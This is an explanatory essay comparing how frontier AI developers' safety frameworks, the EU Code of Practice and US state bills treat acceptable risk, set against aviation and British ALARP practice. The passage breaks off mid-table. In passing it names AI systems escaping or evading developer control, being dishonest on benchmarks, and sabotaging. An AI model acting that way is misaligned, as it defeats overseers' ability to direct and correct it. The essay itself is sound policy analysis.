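# Why developers and regulators avoid stating acceptable risk levels for frontier AI, and how such levels can be elicited

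## What a statement of acceptable risk contains

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models and the governments that oversee those companies speak openly of severe dangers, such as terrorists obtaining biological weapons or AI systems escaping human control, but they rarely say how probable such a disaster would have to be for them to refuse to go ahead.

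In US aviation, by contrast, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still updates the related rules. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing flight controls, engines and other systems on large aircraft.

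Frontier AI has no counterpart to this kind of limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) reports that no AI developer had explicitly set one, though each sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers still relied mostly on thresholds that leave out probability. Several kinds of statement resemble such a limit without giving the acceptable level of risk, so the terms for them need to be kept distinct.

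### The terms

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The definition excludes benefits; somebody weighs them later, when deciding how much risk an activity is worth. A risk threshold, also called risk tolerance, is a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable.

Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards, such as the ability to give a would-be terrorist instructions for obtaining a biological weapon. It doesn't specify a probability of harm. That probability also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared, so two models with the same ability can pose very different risks. A compute threshold is an even less direct measure of risk, because it counts only the arithmetic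 operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to select models for closer study.

A severity threshold specifies an amount of harm, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but not its probability. It is easy to mistake for a risk tolerance because it contains a number. Almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths, so a developer who promised never to take that chance could release almost no capable models. If the developer promised only to avoid "likely" cases, nobody could check whether it had kept the promise.

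Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, while inherent risk is the risk before them. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to some baseline, such as what people could already do with search engines and rival models. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to measure marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, provided the increase is stated in absolute terms. Percentages can mislead because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

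The weak point in judging a model by the risk it adds is the choice of baseline. Some developers compare a model with human performance, others with their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a baseline that keeps moving can hide a steady rise in total risk. If ten releases each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, together they add a full percentage point, even if each release was judged acceptable.

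### Completing an incomplete sentence

If a developer writes, "We keep risks at acceptable levels," no event could show the statement to be false, because the developer can call whatever happened acceptable. A limit that outsiders could hold the developer to must specify the harmful event, its severity, its probability, the period or unit the probability covers, whose activity counts, and how certain the estimate must be.

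A developer might narrow "risks" to "deaths in a biological attack". A limit that covers fewer scenarios covers less of the total risk, so it should be lower. US regulators used to set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast from rocket launches, each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. The developer also needs a rule for deciding which harms count as caused by the model. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal "but-for" test (would the harm have happened without the model?) and suggest that a limit might cover only first-order effects. Such a limit would include an attack by someone who used the model, but not the hardship of workers displaced by AI.

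A statement of acceptable risk needs both a severity and a probability. Adding a probability to the severity threshold "at least 1,000 deaths" gives "at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of at least 1,000 deaths", which begins to define a tolerance. When a harm is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues would let the developer describe its severity as a scenario and give a number only for the probability. Their example allows at most a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That seems a fair stopgap, though it leaves the severity open to dispute, since a hacked pumping station and a month-long national blackout could both count.

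The statement also needs a period or unit, because one in 10,000 per year and one in 10,000 per model are different limits. A developer that allows itself a 1% chance of disaster per model and releases six models in a year has accepted a chance of nearly 6% for the year, if the chances are independent. In aviation the unit is the flight hour, and Campos and colleagues convert the aviation limit to one catastrophe per 114,155 years of flight by a single plane. For AI, Koessler and colleagues consider a period of twelve months, which suits the business calendar. But they point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a one-year period could miss it. They also suspect that the limit needs to cover harm anywhere in the world, because developers sell their services everywhere.

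Perhaps the easiest element to forget is whose activity the limit covers. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, counts all the chemical manufacturing and storage units that one company controls at one location as a single activity, so the company cannot split a dangerous site into many small units that each meet the limit. An AI developer's limit could likewise cover one model, all its models, or its models together with whatever customers build on them. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance more broadly, as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, and hold that a regulator should in principle set it. One company's limit is then only a share of that total. If five companies each keep to a 1% risk a year and the risks are independent, the public faces a risk of almost 5% a year.

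The last element is how certain the developer must be that the risk is below the limit. Suppose the developer's experts think 1 in 20,000 is the most plausible figure but cannot rule out 1 in 500. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the model passes on the best estimate but fails on the cautious one. The developer can require a stated level of confidence or keep a safety margin below the limit. According to Ziosi and colleagues, such a margin has to allow for capabilities that the tests missed, improvements made after the tests, and safeguards that users get around. They find that developers' safety frameworks, the published policies on severe risks, often include no margin.

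The completed sentence might run:

> With our safeguards in place, we are 95% confident that there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that our models, taken together, cause a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people anywhere in the world and that would not have happened without them.

The sentence is ugly, and its limit may be far too loose or too strict, but a critic can now point to the part that is wrong.

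### Two limits and the band between them

A single cut-off suggests that a risk just below it needs no further work. British regulators avoid this by using two limits and requiring risk between them to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

HSE draws the scheme as a triangle that widens as risk grows. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below the lower limit, it is "broadly acceptable", and inspectors do not usually press for further reductions. Between the limits, people tolerate the risk for its benefits, provided that whoever creates the risk keeps reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. For a member of the public, HSE's guideline puts the upper limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and the lower limit at 1 in a million.

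*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. Accepting a risk means taking it as it stands, while tolerating it means living with it, keeping it under review and reducing it further when possible. Operators have a legal duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable to reduce risk at every level, even below the lower limit, where ONR generally stops spending its inspectors' time on further reductions.

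ONR has no formula for how much more counts as "grossly" more, though it takes a factor of ten as its starting point for high risks. At HSE's 2001 value of about £1 million per death prevented, a safeguard that would prevent one expected death every ten years is worth £100,000 a year. If costs and benefits had only to balance, the operator could refuse to pay more than that. With a factor of ten, it must be ready to pay up to £1 million a year. Koessler and colleagues note that critics have called the principle vague and too hard on innovation. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the three-region scheme.

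### One person's risk and the risk of a disaster

HSE's limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million concern individual risk, one person's yearly chance of death. Regulators usually calculate it for a hypothetical person in an exposed position, such as someone living on the boundary of a nuclear site. Societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many people. A hazard can pose very little individual risk but considerable societal risk, as when a rare accident threatens a large city.

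Regulators plot societal risk on an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. Both axes normally run in powers of ten. The curve for an activity never rises from left to right, because accidents that kill 1,000 or more people cannot be more frequent than accidents that kill ten or more. A limit is a line that the curve must stay below. HSE sets one point on such a line. For a major industrial site, it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year.

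To extend the line to other sizes of accident, somebody has to choose its slope. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so 500 deaths would be tolerable at 1 in 50,000 per year. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which lowers the limit to 1 in 500,000 per year. Someone who chooses the steeper slope is treating one large disaster as worse than several smaller ones that kill the same number of people in total.

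### Equal expected deaths, unequal risks

Compare a 1% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 10 million deaths. Multiplying probability by deaths gives the same answer for both:

- 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 expected deaths a year
- 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

A limit on expected deaths alone would treat the two hazards as equal. Anyone who counts every death the same and trusts both probabilities has good reason to agree.

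Many people would not, partly because experience is less likely to reveal an error in the estimate for the larger disaster. Over a century, the 1% event has about a 63% chance of happening at least once, so people would probably learn before long if the estimate were far too low. The larger disaster has about a 1 in 10,000 chance over the same period. If its true probability were a hundred times higher, it would still very probably not happen that century, but the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year instead of 10. ONR similarly notes that in the nuclear industry, rare and very large accidents come with little historical experience and more uncertainty than small and frequent ones, even where the numerical risk is similar.

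A disaster that killed ten million people would also do damage that a death count leaves out. It could cripple the hospitals and governments that survivors would depend on. ONR includes evacuation, relocation and the loss of land among its societal concerns. HSE holds that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

The slope of the F/N line puts a number on the disagreement. Extended from HSE's point at a slope of −1, the line lies a thousand times below both hazards, so they fail equally badly. At a slope of −2 the smaller disaster exceeds the limit 20,000 times over and the larger one 200 million times over. (HSE meant its criterion for industrial sites and doubts that it carries over to very different risks, so this is an exercise in geometry and no verdict on AI.)

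Individual risk can rank the two hazards in the opposite order. If the 1,000 deaths would all occur in one town of 10,000 people, each resident faces a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times HSE's upper limit for the public. If the 10 million deaths would be spread evenly over a world of 8 billion, each person's yearly risk is about 1 in 800 million, far inside the broadly acceptable region. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would shut down the first hazard and ignore the second.

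For deaths, regulators therefore tend to set several pairs of severity and probability, which Koessler and colleagues found to be much more common than a single expected value. The AI developer's completed sentence also needs several pairs, because "1,000 or more" includes 10 million, and the current limit allows the same 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 10 million deaths as of 1,000.

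## What AI developers have committed to

Developers set out what they will do about severe risks in their safety frameworks, so these ought to include a risk tolerance. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023 and describes the frameworks as protocols for keeping risk "at an acceptable level". Laws in the EU and California now refer to them. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all twelve and found no company that combines a severity of harm with a probability.

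A good place to start when checking a framework is the sentence that says when the developer will hold back a model or stop developing it. Any adjective there, such as "acceptable", "severe" or "sufficient", needs a definition, which may be in a footnote. If there is no definition, the reader needs to find out who decides what the word means. It also matters what any number measures, because a framework can give figures for deaths, dollars and test questions without giving one for the chance of a disaster.

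### Severity without probability

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises not to deploy its very capable models until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A footnote defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a usable severity threshold, even if "thousands" is loose, but OpenAI provides no similar definition of "sufficiently."

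OpenAI says in its framework that it evaluates how likely severe harm would be with its safeguards in place, which amounts to estimating residual risk. The framework could include a probability at this point, but OpenAI does not state the likelihood of harm at which it would refuse to deploy, the period that likelihood would cover, or how sure the company would have to be.

OpenAI's capability thresholds don't supply these elements either. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date avoids a moving baseline, although GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists OpenAI among six developers that also consider marginal risk relative to competitors' models. But nobody outside the company can say how much help is meaningful. Within OpenAI, a Safety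 Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, given the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of any such model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. This is a real constraint, but the framework's only criterion for whether the new safeguards were good enough was the word "sufficiently". That wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

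xAI, the developer of the Grok models, also has a severity threshold. In its August 2025 framework, as Stelling and colleagues report, xAI sets it at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. An attack that killed 500 people would count for xAI but fall short of OpenAI's "thousands". It doesn't follow that xAI is more cautious. A company that accepted a 10% chance of 100 deaths would be taking more risk than one that accepted a 1 in 100,000 chance of 5,000. And xAI has no severity threshold at all for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

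### Limits on a test score

xAI's framework looks more numerical than the others because it has two further figures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises them in a comparison of the frameworks. The first concerns biological and chemical weapons: xAI's model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test. The second concerns loss of control, where the model should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for dishonesty.

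Both figures limit a benchmark score rather than risk. If a model answers 1 restricted question in 20 and the chances are independent, somebody who asks 20 such questions has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether an attack follows depends on who is asking, whether the answer is right and what else they need. On MASK, a model could be dishonest in 49 cases out of 100 and still pass, and the score does not measure what harm that dishonesty could cause in a power station or a bank.

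A refusal rate could become one input to an estimate of risk if xAI also estimated how many people would try, how often they would get round the refusals and how many would then succeed. xAI has some of the material for such an estimate, since Stelling and colleagues credit it with the best published description, in five concrete steps, of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. But the Future of Life Institute found no link between xAI's numerical thresholds and any particular threat scenario or safeguard. The commitment is also weak, since xAI says in its framework, as quoted by METR, only that it "may utilize" the thresholds.

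### Scenarios and levels of ability

Meta's July 2025 framework describes severity through scenarios. It lists "catastrophic outcomes" that Meta must strive to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Campos and colleagues would allow such a description in place of a death toll if it came with a probability, but Meta instead gives a rule based on what a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta would release a model that gave no significant help towards a catastrophic scenario and hold back one that did. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a whole scenario if it could not mitigate the danger.

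The word "uniquely" limits this commitment. If a competitor's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it, although it may still make the attack more likely by giving more people the means to carry it out.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, bases its September 2025 framework on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". Stelling and colleagues could find no definition of those terms. The level for weapons comes closer to describing risk. A model reaches it if it helps people with low to medium resources in a way that adds "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm includes a probability, but the framework doesn't give one. For misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend, Google DeepMind says it sets no explicit criteria for accepting risk because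 its thresholds are exploratory.

### Anthropic's "acceptable levels" and "strong argument"

Anthropic used to make the most direct promise about acceptable risk. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promised to "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately put required safeguards in place, but it gave no figure for those levels.

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the commitment to "acceptable levels" as part of the previous policy. Anthropic no longer promises to meet an absolute standard regardless of what its competitors do. It now recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" for safety. For example, if a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly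 more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

"More likely" refers to a probability, but it sets no absolute limit without a starting point and a size for the increase. Anthropic is clearer about severity, at least for novel weapons, where it means events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

The current policy is stronger on whose activity a risk assessment must cover. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, so it cannot assess only one release at a time. For each threat, the company must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Because they weigh the benefits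 when they decide, the risk they accept can differ between reports even if no limit has changed.

These reports would be a natural place to give a figure for residual risk, but the policy doesn't require them to include a probability or a scale for translating words into probabilities. A report that rated the risk of sabotage by an AI system as "very low" would meet the requirements whether its writers meant 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The rating would still have some use, because readers could examine the evidence for it and would notice if "very low" became "low" in the next report. But they could not tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic stopped.

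In other companies' frameworks, a rating that sounds like a probability may measure something else. Microsoft's "low" rating for weapons of mass destruction measures a model's ability. A model gets this rating if it doesn't respond to questions about such weapons or repeats only public information, according to the extracts that METR collected. Cohere, a Canadian developer, does rate the likelihood of various harms, but only in words, from "low" to "very high", according to Stelling and colleagues.

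### How outsiders have rated the frameworks

Two sets of ratings from 2025 include a score for "setting a risk tolerance". The Future of Life Institute published an indicator for five companies in July, and Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published an assessment of all twelve frameworks in December. The institute also gives each framework an overall letter grade, most recently in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The earlier grades here come from the December 2025 edition.

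| Developer | Risk tolerance, July 2025 | Risk tolerance, December 2025 | Whole framework, December 2025 | Whole framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7% | under 10% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 16% | 16% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 3% | under 10% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 24% | 22% | D+ | C− |
| xAI | 57% | 13% | D+ | D |

The percentages agree closely except for xAI's. In July, 80% of the score depended on three equally weighted criteria: whether the company described a tolerance at least in words, whether it attached probabilities at least to scenarios, and whether it gave numbers for both severity and probability. xAI received 90%, 75% and 50% on these. The other 20% was for consulting the public or regulators and for justifying departures from other industries' norms, and all five companies got zero for this part.

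In December xAI received 50% for its description, and no company received more than 10% for combining severity with probability. Under July's weights, 50% on the first criterion and zero on the others gives 13%, which was xAI's December score, so the weights probably stayed the same and the marks changed.

Part of the reason may be that xAI changed its framework after the July scores. Stelling and colleagues note that the final version, of August 2025, removed specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. The raters also seem to have become stricter about what counts as a probability of harm. The August version still had a death toll and two benchmark rates, and a rater who took those rates for probabilities of harm would have scored it much higher. The December score of 13% is the better guide to whether xAI has a risk tolerance.

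Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and marked down phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored most criteria, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. They judged only the text, so a company's score doesn't reflect good practices it keeps private or promises it breaks. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The criteria come from a proposal by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the assessment. A low score therefore partly measures distance from one group's ideal, which the assessors call aspirational.

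Even so, the results suggest that risk tolerance is a particular weakness. The median framework scored 18% overall. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes setting a tolerance.

The newer letter grades are the institute's averages of grades from a panel of seven experts, who considered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and chose their own weights. The grade also covers how a company identifies and treats risks and who makes its decisions, so Anthropic's rise to B− doesn't show that it has moved closer to stating a numerical risk level. The same Future of Life Institute report recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones based on risk. According to the report, all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks, though these sometimes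 lacked quantitative thresholds.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, is harsher. It is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The paper reviewed five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025 and found that none stated the level of residual risk the developer considered acceptable or included a plan to quantify its estimates.

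Their argument is about the risks that a list of dangers leaves out. A developer typically lists the dangers it can foresee, tests for each and adds safeguards. But it may fail to think of a danger, its tests may miss one, or its safeguards may fail. If each of these failures had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. A developer that never estimates these chances is in effect treating whatever it left out as negligible.

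In its policy at the time, for example, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive AI could be dangerous but left it out of its commitments because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Collman and colleagues argue that a well-supported claim that the risk was below some stated percentage would have justified the omission, but a lack of understanding could not. They want the framework to point to a process that produces risk estimates for known and unknown dangers, before and after safeguards. They don't insist that the framework itself contain the numbers, which may need constant revision.

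The authors also believe that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, and they suspect that developers avoid numbers because honest ones would look reckless. Readers can check the claim about the texts without accepting either opinion. Developers have since replaced all five documents, and Anthropic's current policy addresses part of the criticism by requiring an overall assessment of the risk that remains. The claim about acceptable risk has held up better. The December assessment covered later versions of all five frameworks and found none that paired a severity with a probability.

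In their frameworks, developers give some reasons for their caution. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". In the 2026 version, it adds that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It concedes that the resulting flexibility has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft similarly defends qualitative thresholds as a flexible choice while understanding of the risks is still developing.

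These are stronger reasons to doubt a risk estimate than to withhold a risk limit. A company can decide that a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a pandemic is unacceptable even if it doesn't yet know how to measure that chance. It would then have to admit that it could not yet show whether its models met the limit.

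## What governments have required

Governments could oblige companies to make that decision. In May 2024 sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to make it voluntarily when they signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set out the thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and give examples of intolerable situations. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

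The final paragraph of the commitments lets a company define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other relevant factors. A company can therefore meet this commitment by publishing only capability thresholds, without stating a risk tolerance.

Defining thresholds as abilities makes another promise in the same document hard to apply. The companies also promised to go ahead only if they judged that residual risk would stay below the thresholds. Suppose the threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A filter that blocks dangerous requests reduces the risk but doesn't change what the underlying model can do. The company cannot say whether the remaining risk is below the threshold, because risk and ability are different quantities.

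Governments were to give input "as appropriate" on the choice of thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. This plan also started from model capabilities, and included agreeing when those capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards.

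The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already left the acceptable level of risk open in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. The framework defines risk by both probability and consequences but does not prescribe risk tolerance, which NIST says depends on context and is for organisations, industries and policymakers to settle. NIST advises that development and deployment should stop where catastrophic risks are present, but it does not specify how probable a catastrophe must be for that advice to apply.

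### The EU's acceptance criteria

The EU requires more of developers. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, as its chairs stress in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but signatories accept fairly detailed duties.

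Under the Code's final text of July 2025, a signatory must describe and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. For most purposes, it must define measurable "systemic risk tiers", including at least one that the model has not reached. It must define these tiers by model capabilities and may add estimates of risk.

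At an earlier step, the Code does require signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk they identify, but they may do so in words. A rating of "moderate" is enough, as is a matrix entry such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. Samwald and colleagues also give a quantitative example, "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage", with letters in place of numbers.

A signatory could therefore rate its biological risk as "moderate", explain why it considers moderate risk acceptable and proceed. It would also have to include a safety margin, but if its tiers were defined by capability, the margin might be expressed only in test scores. A developer that believes a model becomes dangerous at 60% on some test could set the trigger at 40%. This is sensible engineering, but nobody can tell from it whether the margin halves the chance of a disaster or reduces it a thousandfold.

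The Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. It suggests a probability distribution as one format, so signatories may well end up giving probabilities about timing. A company could then tell regulators that it sees a 70% chance of reaching a dangerous capability by next summer without saying what chance of harm it would accept at that point.

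The Code's real advance over the Seoul commitments is that an official reads the answer. Signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. Before selling a model they also submit a report with a detailed justification for why its risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. An official who reads "moderate" can ask what it means. The Code also requires frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art", so if one developer published a workable limit on probability, the AI Office might argue that the others had fallen behind. (That is a possible use of the wording. Nothing in the Code commits the office to it.)

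### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American legislators have been more willing to specify how severe a harm must be. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the US bills it compared all defined catastrophic risk by high casualties or costs, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. The EU's approach covers a wider range of harms, including rights violations and environmental damage.

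The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) has become the model for other states. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
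- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

This definition supplies several parts of a complete limit: the harmful events, their severity, whose activity counts and a baseline. It excludes information that people could get in similar form from public sources other than AI models of this kind. A developer can therefore argue that the information is already in a textbook, but not that a rival's chatbot provides it. This is stricter than the approach of several companies, which allow themselves comparisons with competitors.

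The definition lacks a probability, a time period and a level of certainty. "Foreseeable" concerns whether someone could have anticipated the harm, and people can anticipate very unlikely events. "Material" presumably rules out trivial risks, but the Act sets no threshold for them. One lawyer might consider a risk material at a 1% yearly chance and another at one in a million, which is 10,000 times lower.

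HSE's criterion for major industrial sites in Britain uses a severity of 50 or more deaths, nearly the same as California's, but adds a yearly frequency. California could not adopt that frequency unchanged, partly because its definition also counts serious injuries, but the comparison shows that adding a frequency would take little text.

SB 53 does not prohibit catastrophic risks of any size. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate. The figure of 50 people determines which dangers the framework has to cover. A company that published a framework openly accepting a 10% yearly chance of such a disaster, and then followed it, would comply with these provisions on their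 face, though it might well face legal action under other laws.

From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates each year to the Act's definitions of "frontier model" and the two classes of developer. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

### New York and Illinois

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed a first version of the state's law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The state can therefore enforce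 a risk limit if the developer has written one into its framework. It would be much easier to show in court that a developer had broken a promise to stay below a maximum yearly probability than a promise of "adequate" safeguards.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's main addition is a mandatory audit by an independent third party. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that one chamber passed, requires the auditor to check each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and to assess the developer's internal controls. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

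An audit could catch a company that ignores its framework. But the auditor's task is to check compliance, and a lax framework is easier to comply with than a strict one. An auditor could truthfully give a clean report to a company whose safeguards leave far more risk than the public would accept.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The auditor would also need a risk limit to judge whether a company had taken too much risk.

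### When Washington could block a model

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October 2026. One proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, closely follows the state laws. Roll Call reports that it uses the words "a foreseeable and material risk" with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and would have developers disclose the thresholds they used. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft does not require the harm to come from a single incident. If twenty attackers each used a model to kill ten people in separate attacks, no attack would reach California's threshold, but the 200 deaths together might reach the federal one.

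Anthropic has proposed the same figures as the threshold for a stronger government power, that of blocking a model. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that the company had pitched a draft bill to lawmakers. Under the bill, as relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report such risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could order a suspension.

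Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the severity threshold is very high, since the government could do nothing about a model that might kill only a few people. This is overstated, because the bill would also require testing, disclosure and independent evaluation, but the government could not block such a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

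The word "imminent" matters at least as much as the figure of 50 people. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had recommended a definition in line with California's, based on a "foreseeable and material" risk. "Material" at least concerns how large a risk is, whereas "imminent" concerns how soon the harm will come. If a model had a 20% chance of enabling a biological attack three years after its release, most people would call the risk material, but a judge might not call it imminent.

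The stricter word can be defended, since a power to take a product off the market arguably needs a higher bar than a duty to publish a document. A judge could also find that the danger begins on the day of release, when would-be attackers get access. Either way, the judge would have to decide how probable the harm must be, probably in a hurry and with the developer's lawyers present.

The federal government has already stopped models without any such test. It forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA. It is uncertain whether Congress will replace such improvisation with a statute. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that her sources saw only one bill with a chance before 2027, and it was a different bill, from Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune.

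### How far the pattern holds

| Instrument | Probability | Severity | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, 2023 | No figure | No figure | Organisations, industries and policymakers |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No figure; risk estimates optional | "Severe", without a figure | Each company, with government input "as appropriate" |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Developer must estimate it, in words or numbers; no limit | Developer must estimate it; no limit | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |
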